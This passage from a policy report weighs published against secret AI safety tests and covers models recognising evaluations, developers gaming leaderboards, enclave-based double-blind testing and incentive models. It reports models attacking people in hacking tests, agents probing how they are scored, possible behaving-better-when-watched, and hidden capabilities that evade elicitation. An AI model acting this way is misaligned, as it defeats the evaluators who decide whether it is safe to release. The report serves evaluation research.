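| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The three Claude models released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked. They were also much more likely to flag the challenge as a possible test of their alignment (whether they act as intended and respect limits), which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation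 is right.

GPT-6 Astra's result is also difficult to interpret because, in 89% of runs, Astra correctly identified its tool results as fabricated in its reasoning. It may have attacked because it had concluded that nobody could get hurt, in which case 32% is too high an estimate for real use.

OpenAI's system card for Astra describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But Sol did better than Astra in UK AISI's hacking test. Coding and hacking are different enough that the results could both be right, and OpenAI acknowledges that test recognition limits what its alignment tests can show.

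Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's output states that it is in a simulation. A release gate that followed this advice would count such failures but would still need a rule for models that pass after recognizing the test. METR (2026) had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often reasoned about the test environment. METR wanted assurance that OpenAI's models weren't merely learning to evade the monitoring system, but called this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" because validation requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

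### Whether secrecy prevents recognition

At least one model has identified a particular published test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted its answers. It could not have done so if the test had never been online. BrowseComp measures search skills, though, so these cases don't show how often models identify published safety tests or whether they behave better when they do.

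There is also direct evidence that models can recognise unpublished tests. UK AISI built its 100 challenges after the July incident, so the models had almost certainly not trained on them, yet several often suspected they were being tested. They probably reacted to signs that the situation was artificial, and secret scenarios can contain such signs as easily as public ones.

None of these studies compares how well models recognise a published test with how well they recognise a secret one built the same way, so any estimate of the effect of publication is an inference. Supporters of secrecy can reasonably argue that published scenarios and transcripts show later models what a tester's work looks like. Publishing every response, as some researchers want, would provide the most examples. But the internet already contains thousands of test questions and many discussions of AI testing, so one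 tester withholding a test may make little difference to what models learn about tests in general.

Hsu and Arnesen's experiment suggests that a test's published design may matter more than its questions. A model whose training data included the design could know what the test measures even if the questions were kept secret. This could make the score less accurate, if the model behaves better than it would with real users, or more accurate, if the model stops misreading the test and behaves more as it normally does.

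The experiment with published, hidden and independently written scenarios could help show whether secrecy keeps models from recognising tests. The tester would only have to record how often each model recognised each set as a test, preferably using more than one method. If recognition rose mainly on the published set, that would be good evidence that secrecy helps, but if it rose equally on all three, secrecy would offer little protection.

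Li and colleagues want testers to report recognition scores alongside safety results as standard practice. A confidential tester could do this without revealing any questions. Readers of a public summary would then at least know how cautiously to interpret a good result.

### Scenarios drawn from real use

Testers can also make their scenarios harder to distinguish from ordinary use by building them from real conversations. Li and colleagues discuss a technique in which the tester removes the last answer from a real conversation and has another model write a new one. But they found that some traces of the original model remain. Conversations that had begun with GPT or Gemini models still looked more test-like than those that had begun with Claude models, even after the tester had replaced the last nine messages.

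OpenAI has also built tests from incidents in which its agents misbehaved. It reports that improving a model's results on these tests led to safer behavior in actual use. This is more useful evidence for deciding whether to release a model than a high score alone, because it connects test results to how the model behaves in use.

Published and confidential tests can both use this remedy. A tester can publish its method for selecting real cases and draw new ones for each model, or use the same procedure and keep everything secret. Keeping the cases secret will often be easier, since real conversations contain private information that nobody should publish. The developer usually holds the records, so an outside tester needs its cooperation.

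Past use is a poor source of test scenarios for abilities that no earlier model had and for rare but catastrophic cases, such as an attempt to make a biological weapon. Agents are also harder to test because they act on their surroundings. If the tester simulates the replies from websites and other software, the model may notice, as GPT-6 Astra usually did. Connecting the model to the real internet makes the test more realistic, but in July it also allowed Mythos 5 to target a real person.

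## How long a secret test stays secret and useful

A secret test becomes a little less secret each time someone uses it. The tester usually has to send the questions to the developer's computers, and even if nobody at the company reads the questions, the developer can learn something about them from the scores. A developer can also test many versions of a model and keep the one with the luckiest score. Testers have ways to slow this down. In 2026, Google and several partners tried a test in which Google's model answered questions that Google couldn't read.

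### Sending the questions to the developer

Outside testers usually use a commercial model through the same online interface as its customers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that the developer then receives every prompt in plain text. A contract can forbid the developer to train on the prompts, and the developer can promise not to record them, but the tester has to trust the developer to keep its word and make no mistakes.

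Some researchers have accidentally leaked test questions. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) reviewed studies of ChatGPT and counted those in which researchers had entered test data through its website, where OpenAI's data policy let the company use it to improve its models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on outside testing has focused on protecting developers' secrets and often overlooked the testers'.

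The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests models on abstract puzzles, admits in its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, that some of its hidden tasks may leak. One version of its test, ARC-AGI-2, has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The foundation sends one set, which it calls "semi-private", to commercial developers' interfaces. Only a few trusted parties have access to the other set, which decides a competition.

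Developers must agree to retain no data from the semi-private set. The foundation runs the test once per score and doesn't let developers use it to improve a model step by step. It also keeps web search switched off, because a model that searched for help could put a hidden task on the web. To spot leaks, it tracks the gap between models' scores on public and semi-private tasks. If the gap narrows, the hidden tasks may have reached the training data. This is weak evidence, because models that are very good at the puzzles would also do well on both sets, and because with 120 tasks, luck alone typically shifts a score near 50% by four or five points.

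Besides the agreements, the foundation relies mainly on introducing a new version of the test about once a year. That schedule reflects one organization's judgment of how long a secret test remains useful. The number of runs probably matters more than the number of months. Suppose there is a 2% chance, each time a tester runs a secret test, that the developer accidentally keeps a copy. After 30 runs, the chance of at least one retained copy is about 45%, whether the runs took three months or three years.

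A promise to keep no data can also conflict with a developer's efforts to catch misuse. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for its most advanced models for at least 30 days, and longer if they are part of a safety investigation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic introduced this rule with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its hidden tasks on the model. The rule would be a bigger problem for a dangerous-capability test, because its questions may look just like the misuse Anthropic investigates.

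Customers objected too. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that Anthropic responded with a system meant to give customers the same privacy they would have if Anthropic kept none of their data. A tester who uses that system still has to trust that it works as Anthropic describes.

### The best of 27 tries

Even perfect secrecy doesn't stop a developer from testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Meta reportedly did this with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, which let developers see their scores in private and choose which version to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 versions from Meta and found that Google had also tested ten in the first three months of 2025.

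The researchers, several of whom work for Cohere, a competing developer, could count the versions but not see their scores, so they couldn't measure how much Meta had gained.

Luck alone can raise the best score when a developer tests many models. Suppose a developer tests 27 models on 500 questions, and each model would get half right in the long run. The standard error, which is the typical error from luck in one score, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a bell curve is about 2 standard errors above the average, so the best model would score about 54.5%, or 4.5 points too high.

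| Equal models tested | Average luck of the best one, in standard errors | Points gained on 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.6 |

The first few extra tries raise the best score the most. The real gain would usually be smaller than in the table, because versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right, so their scores differ less by chance. A longer test also reduces the gain. With 12,000 questions, the number in AILuminate's official set, the best of 27 scores would be about 0.9 points too high.

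Repeated tries can greatly raise a model's chance of passing a release gate. In the earlier example of a gate that allows 4 failures in 200 safeguard scenarios, a model that fails 4% of the time has about a 10% chance of passing. Seven independent tries would give the developer an even chance of at least one pass, and 27 would raise that chance to more than 90%.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model on Chatbot Arena twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which operates the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was just noise. That is true, but a developer who can keep the higher score benefits from that noise.

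The two sides also disagree about how large the effect is. Singh and colleagues describe their simulation's result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena argues that the simulation counted real differences between versions as well as luck, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a test's purpose.

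LMArena is right to separate luck from finding the best model, and its estimate of the luck seems more realistic because it started from real votes. But the argument about finding the best model applies to a release decision only if the developer releases the version that passed. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee of that on Chatbot Arena.

The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which sets out Arena's policy, still lets developers test several unreleased versions and get the results privately. If they want a score published before release, they must confirm in writing that they will release the identical model. Arena also marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes correct the bias because they played no part in the developer's choice of version.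 A tester with hidden questions could do the same by retesting the chosen version on questions the tester has never used.

Testing many versions also gives a developer more of the site's prompts. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of them when they entered one version of a model and 19.4% when they entered three. They then trained a model on data from the site. When such data made up 70% of the training examples, the share of the model's answers that beat a rival's rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts taken from the site. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a developer would gain on the live site.

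### Learning from the scores alone

A developer who never sees a question can still learn from the scores. On Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, participants submit answers to a test whose correct answers the organizers hide. They see their score and can then submit again. In *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), two computer scientists describe how a participant who knows nothing about the subject could cheat on a test of yes-or-no questions:

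1. Fill in many answer sheets at random.
2. Submit each sheet and note its score.
3. Throw away the sheets that got fewer than half the answers right.
4. Make a new sheet that gives, for each question, the most common answer on the remaining sheets.

Each remaining sheet is right slightly more than half the time, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 500 questions and 100 random sheets, the new sheet would get about 60% right on average, but still only 50% on other questions. Blum and Hardt showed this in a simulated contest with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which counted toward the visible score. The cheater's score rose on those 4,000 but stayed at chance on the rest.

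A developer can do something similar without intending to cheat. If a team adjusts a model's training a hundred times and keeps every change that raises its score on the hidden test, some of those changes will help only with those particular questions.

### Telling developers less about each try

Testers can make a hidden test last longer by revealing less each time they use it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed one way to do this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Researchers usually train a model on one part of their data and check it on another, the holdout. If they keep adjusting the model after each check, it gradually becomes fitted to the holdout too, and the checks become a poor measure of how it performs on new data.

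With the *reusable holdout*, the researchers can consult the holdout data only through a program called Thresholdout, which measures the result on both the training data and the holdout. If the two results are close, it returns the training result, which the researchers could already calculate. If they differ too much, it returns the holdout result with a small random error added. The program stops returning results after it has done this a fixed number of times.

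Researchers whose results hold up therefore learn almost nothing about the holdout and can keep using it for a very long time. They learn a little more each time a result doesn't hold up, so the program limits how often that can happen.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data, where no model could be expected to be right more than 50% of the time. They used 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 for the holdout, and each example had 10,000 random measurements. They built a model from the 500 measurements that seemed most useful in both sets. On an ordinary holdout, the model appeared to be over 63% accurate. Thresholdout prevented this error, with settings looser than the mathematical proof requires.

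A tester with a practice set and a hidden set from the same pool, as in AILuminate, could use this method to report scores. But Dwork and colleagues let scores on the two sets differ by about four percentage points before the program reacted. That tolerance is too wide if the release decision depends on whether a model's failure rate is 2% or 4%. Halving it takes roughly four times as many questions.

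Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler. It shows participants a new score only if that score beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The cheater with the random answer sheets learns little, because few sheets beat the best so far. If participants submit 1,000 times instead of ten, the possible error in an ordinary ranking becomes about ten times as large, while the limit Blum and Hardt prove for the Ladder's error rises by less than half.

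They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition on judging photos. The ranking hardly changed, because the participants had done little overfitting. People who use the score only to check whether they have clearly improved already do roughly what the Ladder requires. This is some reassurance about honest developers, though a release decision gives them a much stronger incentive to overfit than a photo contest.

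Participants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Regulators should be able to prevent duplicate accounts more easily than Kaggle, since they know which companies are submitting models.

Neither method stops a developer from copying questions from its own interface, or removes the luck in picking the highest-scoring of many equally good models. Blum and Hardt prove that some error from this luck remains under any reporting rule, although it grows slowly with the number of submissions.

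For a release decision, the tester could reveal even less by telling the developer only whether the model passed, but then the developer wouldn't know what to repair. The tester could instead show the developer some of the failures and retire those questions, which would mean writing new ones after every failed test.

### A test that neither side can read

In the 2026 pilot, Google, its partners and the nonprofit OpenMined tried to stop the test from leaking through the developer's interface. They used a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it.

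Before sending in anything secret, both sides need to know what software the enclave is running. They find out through *attestation*. As each layer of software loads, the enclave calculates its hash, the kind of code that would reveal tampering with Cruz and Aji's sealed exam. The chip signs these hashes with a private key that it derives from a secret built in at the factory, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let outsiders check the signature. If the hashes match those of the software that both sides expect, they can send in their data. Trask and colleagues describe the whole procedure in seven steps:

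1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the tester prepares the prompts and the test code.
2. One of them rents the enclave and starts it. That side can switch it off but has no other special powers.
3. Both sides ask the enclave for its signed hashes and check them.
4. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test, so each can write code that works with the other's.
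5. Each side sends its secret material and code into the enclave through an encrypted connection. It may black out parts of the code.
6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. A program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions, which can't send data out.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed on.

The approval in step 6 matters because encryption wouldn't protect the prompts if the developer's own code copied them and sent them out. In the basic design, only overall results leave the enclave, which then shuts down.

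The partners ran two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google DeepMind's smaller models. For the first, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers, so in this case the tester received more than overall results. For the second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

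OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that the protection worked in both directions and that Google DeepMind didn't see the answers either. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only public material. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test had five questions.

### What the pilot found and cost

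Trask and colleagues don't publish scores or the number of prompts. The main result is that two organizations agreed to put a commercial model and a secret test into the same enclave, and the test ran. The pilot doesn't show how safe the model is, or whether it would have scored differently on a test that Google could read.

Trask and colleagues don't give a cost in dollars. The test ran on a single rented machine with one Nvidia H100 chip. They cite Nvidia's figure that the protection adds less than 5% to the computing work, but they don't report measuring it themselves. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. A company that releases several models a year could reuse much of the legal and review work, so later tests should be cheaper.

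### Whom the tester still has to trust

The chip makers are the first weak point. If the secrets in the chips leaked, or a manufacturer mishandled the keys it uses to vouch for its chips, the signatures would no longer prove anything. Outsiders also can't inspect some of the chips' most basic software. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company could normally read the data only by colluding with a chip maker, and they consider such collusion unlikely.

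The pilot depended more on Google than that argument suggests. Google owned the model and the cloud service, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could read the operating system's source code but couldn't rebuild an identical copy to check it. Some of Gemini's code relied on Google's own components, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. The partners therefore couldn't inspect all the code or restrict it to approved functions, which AVERI knew and accepted.

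The tester still had to trust Google, though less than if it had sent the prompts through the ordinary interface. Running the test on another company's cloud would help, since Google would no longer control the computer that holds the prompts. For a safeguard test, the developer would also have to put the filters and monitors that protect real users into the enclave.

An enclave doesn't prevent selection either, because a developer could submit 27 versions one after another. But the enclave could sign a hash of each version's weights. A regulator could then count the versions and check that the developer released the one that passed, instead of relying on a written assurance like Arena's.

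### Agents that need tools

Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind tests to be especially important for cybersecurity. But tests of hacking ability usually give the model tools and a network, while the pilot only sent prompts and collected answers. If an agent used the real internet, its searches and messages could reveal the task, so the tester would have to put simulated websites and other software inside the enclave. Both sides would then have more code to review, and the model might detect that its surroundings were artificial, as GPT-6 Astra often did.

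Model size is another obstacle. The largest models need many machines working together, and Trask and colleagues leave protected connections between those machines for future work. Until someone solves this, the method will suit small models better than the ones whose release worries people most.

Testers of AI agents also have to protect the scoring system from the agents themselves. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test had tried to learn how the test scored them. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a model from tampering with its test, because altered software would no longer match its signed hash and the machine would halt. But the hashes they describe record the software as it loads, so the enclave would probably have to keep checking during the test to catch changes an agent makes later.

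## How each regime changes what developers fix

A test that stays secret gives a more trustworthy score, but secrecy also affects what developers fix, because they decide that according to what they expect the test to find. A developer who knows the questions may fix only the problems they cover. One who doesn't know them may fix everything, or may decide that the test is unlikely to catch any particular problem and fix nothing. Economists have studied when people respond in each of these ways.

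### Where to put the police

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear compares exams to police patrols. If the police announce where they are, drivers will slow down there and speed everywhere else, which is a reason to keep the locations secret. But if there are only a few police, drivers who don't know the locations may take the risk and speed everywhere. Announcing the patrols would at least stop speeding on those roads.

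The same reasoning applies to a safeguard test. Suppose there are *n* hazards, such as kinds of harmful request that a chatbot should refuse, and the test covers *m* of them. Fixing a hazard costs the developer *V*, and failing on a tested hazard costs it *K*.

- If the tester announces the *m* hazards, the developer fixes them as long as *K* is greater than *V*, and ignores the others.
- If the tester picks them at random and keeps them secret, the chance that the test covers any one hazard is *m/n*. The developer expects to lose *K* × *m/n* on each hazard it leaves alone. It fixes all of them if that is more than *V*, and otherwise none.

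Announcing is therefore better when *V* lies between *K* × *m/n* and *K*.

Suppose there are 100 hazards, each costs 1 to fix, and the test covers 10. If the penalty for failing on a tested hazard is 5, a developer facing a secret test expects to lose only 0.5 on each unfixed hazard, so it fixes none. An announced test would make it fix the 10 that are covered. If the penalty is 20, the expected loss rises to 2, so the secret test makes the developer fix all 100, while the announced test still gets only 10 fixed. The secret test starts to work once the penalty rises above 10. It can also work with a lower penalty if it covers more hazards. With a penalty of 5, it would need to cover 21.

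The tester can also publish a list that is longer than the test. If the 10 questions come from a list of 49 hazards and the penalty is 5, the developer expects to lose about 1.02 on each listed hazard it leaves unfixed, so it fixes all 49. The table shows how many hazards the developer fixes under each policy.

| Penalty for failing on a tested hazard | Announced test | Secret test | Secret questions from the best published list |
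|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 49 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Lazear allows for such middle policies in his working paper *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004). He describes how the California Highway Patrol announced before a holiday weekend that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of one highway. Drivers knew the road but not the exact spots. In this example, the middle policy does at least as well as either extreme. A test with a public design and hidden questions works in much the same way.

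### Expensive fixes, uncertain penalties and predictable questions

Some hazards cost more to fix than others. Suppose half of them cost 1 and half cost 4, and the penalty is 20. A secret test then makes the developer fix the 50 cheap hazards and leave the 50 expensive ones, because it expects to lose only 2 on each hazard it leaves unfixed. The tester can do better by drawing five questions secretly from the cheap hazards and five from a published list of 24 expensive ones. The developer now expects to lose slightly more than 4 on each listed hazard it leaves unfixed, so it fixes those 24 as well as the 50 cheap ones. Lazear similarly advises teachers to announce the difficult material and be vaguer about the easy material. He also suggests putting police where accidents do the most harm, and a tester could likewise give more questions to the worst hazards.

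Lazear's model assumes that each fix is separate, which he admits is unrealistic for learning. If training a chatbot to refuse some harmful requests also teaches it to refuse similar ones, developers preparing for an announced test will fix more than the hazards it covers.

A release gate blocks the release if there are too many failures, instead of charging a fixed fine for each one. Suppose a single failure on 10 secret questions is enough to block it. Until the developer has fixed most of the hazards, one more fix barely improves its chance of passing, so it will fix all 100 if a blocked release costs it more than 100, and none if it costs less. With announced questions, it will fix the 10 hazards they test if a blocked release costs more than 10. Allowing some failures weakens the incentive slightly. If the gate allows two and a blocked release costs 200, the developer's cheapest plan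 is to fix 95 hazards and accept a less than 1% chance of being blocked.

Retests can make the penalty much smaller. If the tester tells a developer which questions its model failed and then asks the same ones again, the secret test works like an announced one from the second try onward, and the only penalty for failing is the delay. Lazear also points out that higher stakes give people more reason to find out what a test will cover. A large penalty therefore makes secrecy more effective but also gives developers a stronger motive to learn the questions in advance.

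Secret questions must also be hard to predict. Lazear cites the education researcher Daniel Koretz's example of a mathematics test that always asked about regular polygons and never about irregular ones. Teachers notice such patterns. If developers correctly guess that all 10 questions will come from the same 20 hazards as last year, they will fix those and ignore the other 80, even if the penalty is 20.

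Wrong guesses about a hidden rule can also lead to errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies decisions such as credit scoring, in which people try to work out a hidden rule and game it. A rule designed to allow for gaming may misjudge people who guess wrong and game a different rule. The researchers call the resulting increase in errors the "price of opacity" and give a condition under which publishing the rule is better. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) examines people who respond to an average of past rules. Hiding the current rule can then increase the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes, by a factor that depends on how much weight people give to older rules.

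The drivers in Lazear's speeding example know the roads, even when they don't know where the police are. A developer who doesn't know what a test covers can't know which 100 hazards to consider, so Lazear's argument for secrecy supports hiding a test's questions but not its design.

### Hiding how much each score counts

When a test combines several scores, the tester can publish all the measures and hide how much each one counts. The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that people preparing for civil service exams would study every subject if they couldn't know which part the exam would cover. Supporters of secret bank stress tests make a related argument.

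In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) worked out when it helps to hide how much each task counts toward a worker's pay. In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer doesn't. If the employer publishes the weights, the worker neglects the harder task. They prove that offering a choice of published payment formulas doesn't solve this when pay rises linearly with performance. The employer can instead announce two sets of weights and promise to choose between them at random after the worker has finished.

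Suppose a developer can spend its safety budget on 11 points of protection against hacking, 10 points against bioweapons, or half of each. The table shows the developer's total score if both kinds count equally, and if the tester will randomly choose one to count for 80%, leaving 20% for the other.

| How the developer spends the budget | Equal weights, published | Hacking counts 80% | Hacking counts 20% |
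|---|---|---|---|
| All on hacking | 5.5 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| Half on each | 5.25 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

With published weights, a developer scores highest by ignoring bioweapons. Random weights don't change the average scores, but a developer that spends everything on hacking may score 2.2. A cautious developer will give up a quarter of a point on average to avoid that risk, but one that doesn't mind risk will still ignore bioweapons.

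Hidden weights therefore help only under certain conditions. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published scheme is better if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker isn't cautious enough to work on both, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance. They also identify three situations in which random weights beat every published scheme of the kind they study:

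- the worker only slightly prefers one task;
- the worker is very cautious, and the scores contain little random error;
- the random errors in the two scores are small or tend to go in the same direction, so combining the scores does little to cancel them out.

Even then, random weights impose more risk on the worker, and the employer has to pay higher wages to compensate. A regulator doesn't pay developers, so they would bear the added risk uncompensated.

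A pass mark can change the result. If the developer in the table needs 5 points, it always passes by splitting its budget, but passes only half the time by spending everything on protection against hacking, so even a developer that doesn't mind risk will split its budget. If it needs 6 points, splitting always fails, so its best chance is to spend everything on one kind of protection and hope it counts more. A tester who hides the weights should therefore set the mark where a balanced effort is enough to pass.

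### Leaving the decision partly to chance

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, consider a rule that is completely public but gives some candidates only a chance of passing. In one example, scores range from 1 to 100, and only candidates whose honest score is at least 50 deserve to pass. Candidates can inflate their scores, but the burden of raising a score by three points cancels out the benefit of passing.

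If the pass mark were 50, candidates with 48 or 49 would gain by cheating. Raising it to 52 would stop them, but candidates who deserve to pass with 50 or 51 would then have to inflate their scores. A random rule can remove this waste. The tester could, for example, pass a third of candidates who score 49, two-thirds of those who score 50, and everyone above that. Faking an extra point would then take as much effort as the added chance of passing is worth, so nobody would have a reason to cheat. But the tester would sometimes pass a candidate with 49 or reject one with 50.

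Braverman and Garg measure a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the effort that deserving candidates waste on gaming. They prove that, under reasonable assumptions about how much effort gaming takes, the most efficient random rule gives nobody a reason to game. The proof applies to tests with a single score and assumes that gaming doesn't make a candidate any better. That assumption holds for a developer who trains a model to refuse only the tested requests. But if a developer's preparation makes the model safer, a rule that discourages it does harm.

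The tester must also be able to keep its promise to use a random rule. Once all developers report honest scores, the tester could make fewer mistakes by switching to a fixed pass mark of 50. Developers who expect the switch will start gaming the test again. Random rules may also be illegal where applicants with identical results must get identical decisions, and a regulator would struggle to justify releasing a dangerous model on the basis of a random draw.

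Randomizing the scores may be more practical than randomizing the decision. Braverman and Garg show that noisier scores can sometimes make decisions more accurate when people game the test, and they consider this easier to commit to than a random decision. Truong and colleagues note that a hidden set of changing questions has a similar effect, because the same model may score differently each time. The tester can then apply the same pass mark to everyone. The noise still causes errors, so it is worthwhile only if it discourages enough gaming.

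### A simulated market of developers

In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, making all 13 benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on ten of them and widened it on three. Over 40 monthly rounds, the six simulated developers divided their budgets between research, safety and product work. They could see the scores but had to guess how much each benchmark rewarded each skill. On average, the benchmarks rewarded reasoning and coding more than users needed, so developers who pursued high scores built models with the wrong mix of skills.

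The gaps changed because the researchers weighted skills slightly differently in the hidden questions. Suppose a model scores 80 on reasoning and 60 on knowledge. If a tenth of a test's weight moves from knowledge to reasoning, the model's total score rises by two points, although the model is no more useful. Moving the weight the other way lowers the score by the same amount. On most of the benchmarks, hiding the questions moved weight away from the skills the developers' models were best at, so inflated scores fell closer to what users experienced.

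In the version of the simulation where developers followed simple rules, secrecy hardly changed what they built. Changes in scoring accounted for 93% to 96% of the change in the gaps, and on 11 benchmarks, changes in the developers' abilities had no effect distinguishable from zero. In the main version, language models made the developers' decisions and may have responded more to secrecy, but Dave and colleagues didn't separate the effects of scoring and ability there. The simulation is therefore better evidence about what hidden tests measure than about whether they make developers fix more.

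The main pattern is stable within the simulation. The same three gaps widened in all ten runs with language models, and the version with simple rules gave the same direction for 12 of the 13 benchmarks. But the pattern depends on the researchers' assumptions, and four of the 13 results changed direction when they counted only the users who cared most about safety. The simulation also represents a market in which developers compete on public rankings, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the result would apply where a regulator decides what can be sold. Such a simulation can show that private tests could widen a gap and suggest where to look, but it can't show how often this happens.

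### Trying less hard on dangerous-capability tests

A low score helps a developer pass a dangerous-capability test, and an easy way to get one is to put less effort into *elicitation*, the testers' term for drawing out a model's abilities. Elicitation includes writing good prompts, providing tools, allowing more computing power and training the model further. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power for training.

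Hiding the questions doesn't solve the problem of weak elicitation, which can lower the score on many tasks at once, including secret ones. In Lazear's model, by contrast, the developer deals with hazards one at a time, so it matters whether the developer knows which ones the test covers.

Even the format of a test can hide what a new model can do. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe how OpenAI tested its o3 model on troubleshooting virology experiments, using questions with one correct choice each. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report could have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this task. SecureBio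 published its recommendation after that report, so this doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to hide anything.

Limits on computing power can have a larger effect. UK AISI tested leading models on long tasks, including hacking, with much more computing power than usual. It found that tests with fixed limits can systematically underestimate what models can do, especially newer ones. A published protocol with a fixed limit will become more lenient with each generation of models. The protocol could instead require testers to raise the limit until the score stops improving. That costs more, and the institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

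Whether publication or secrecy makes weak elicitation easier depends on what the tester publishes and who runs the test. When developers test their own models, keeping the settings secret makes weak elicitation easier, because outsiders can't tell whether the developer tried hard enough. Reed and colleagues examined reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. None fully described the elicitation or specified what result would prove its conclusions wrong.

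McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard to fix this. They want developers to state the exact model version, which safeguards were on, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how it performed under other conditions. Developers could give sensitive details to an independent organization, which would add a statement to the report. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls for developers to report results from both before and after they apply safeguards.

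When an outside organization runs the test, hiding the tasks helps because the developer can't train the model to fail them. But the developer can still withhold what the tester needs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers often get limited access, information and time. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers built models with hidden abilities and tried to draw those abilities out. On a programming task, only further training worked, so a tester who isn't allowed to train the model could miss a dangerous ability.

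The EU's code of practice partly addresses this. Developers who sign it must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what likely misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A tester can publish those requirements and the settings while hiding the tasks, which makes it harder to use weak elicitation or to train a model to fail the tests.

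Regulators could also check developers' own tests the way tax authorities check returns, which is another of Lazear's examples. Suppose weak elicitation on one test is worth 50 to a developer, and the regulator secretly chooses one test in ten to repeat with more effort. To deter cheating, the penalty must be more than 500. If the law doesn't allow such a large penalty, the regulator would do better to announce which tests it will repeat, so that developers run at least those properly.

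### Planning around an unpredictable gate

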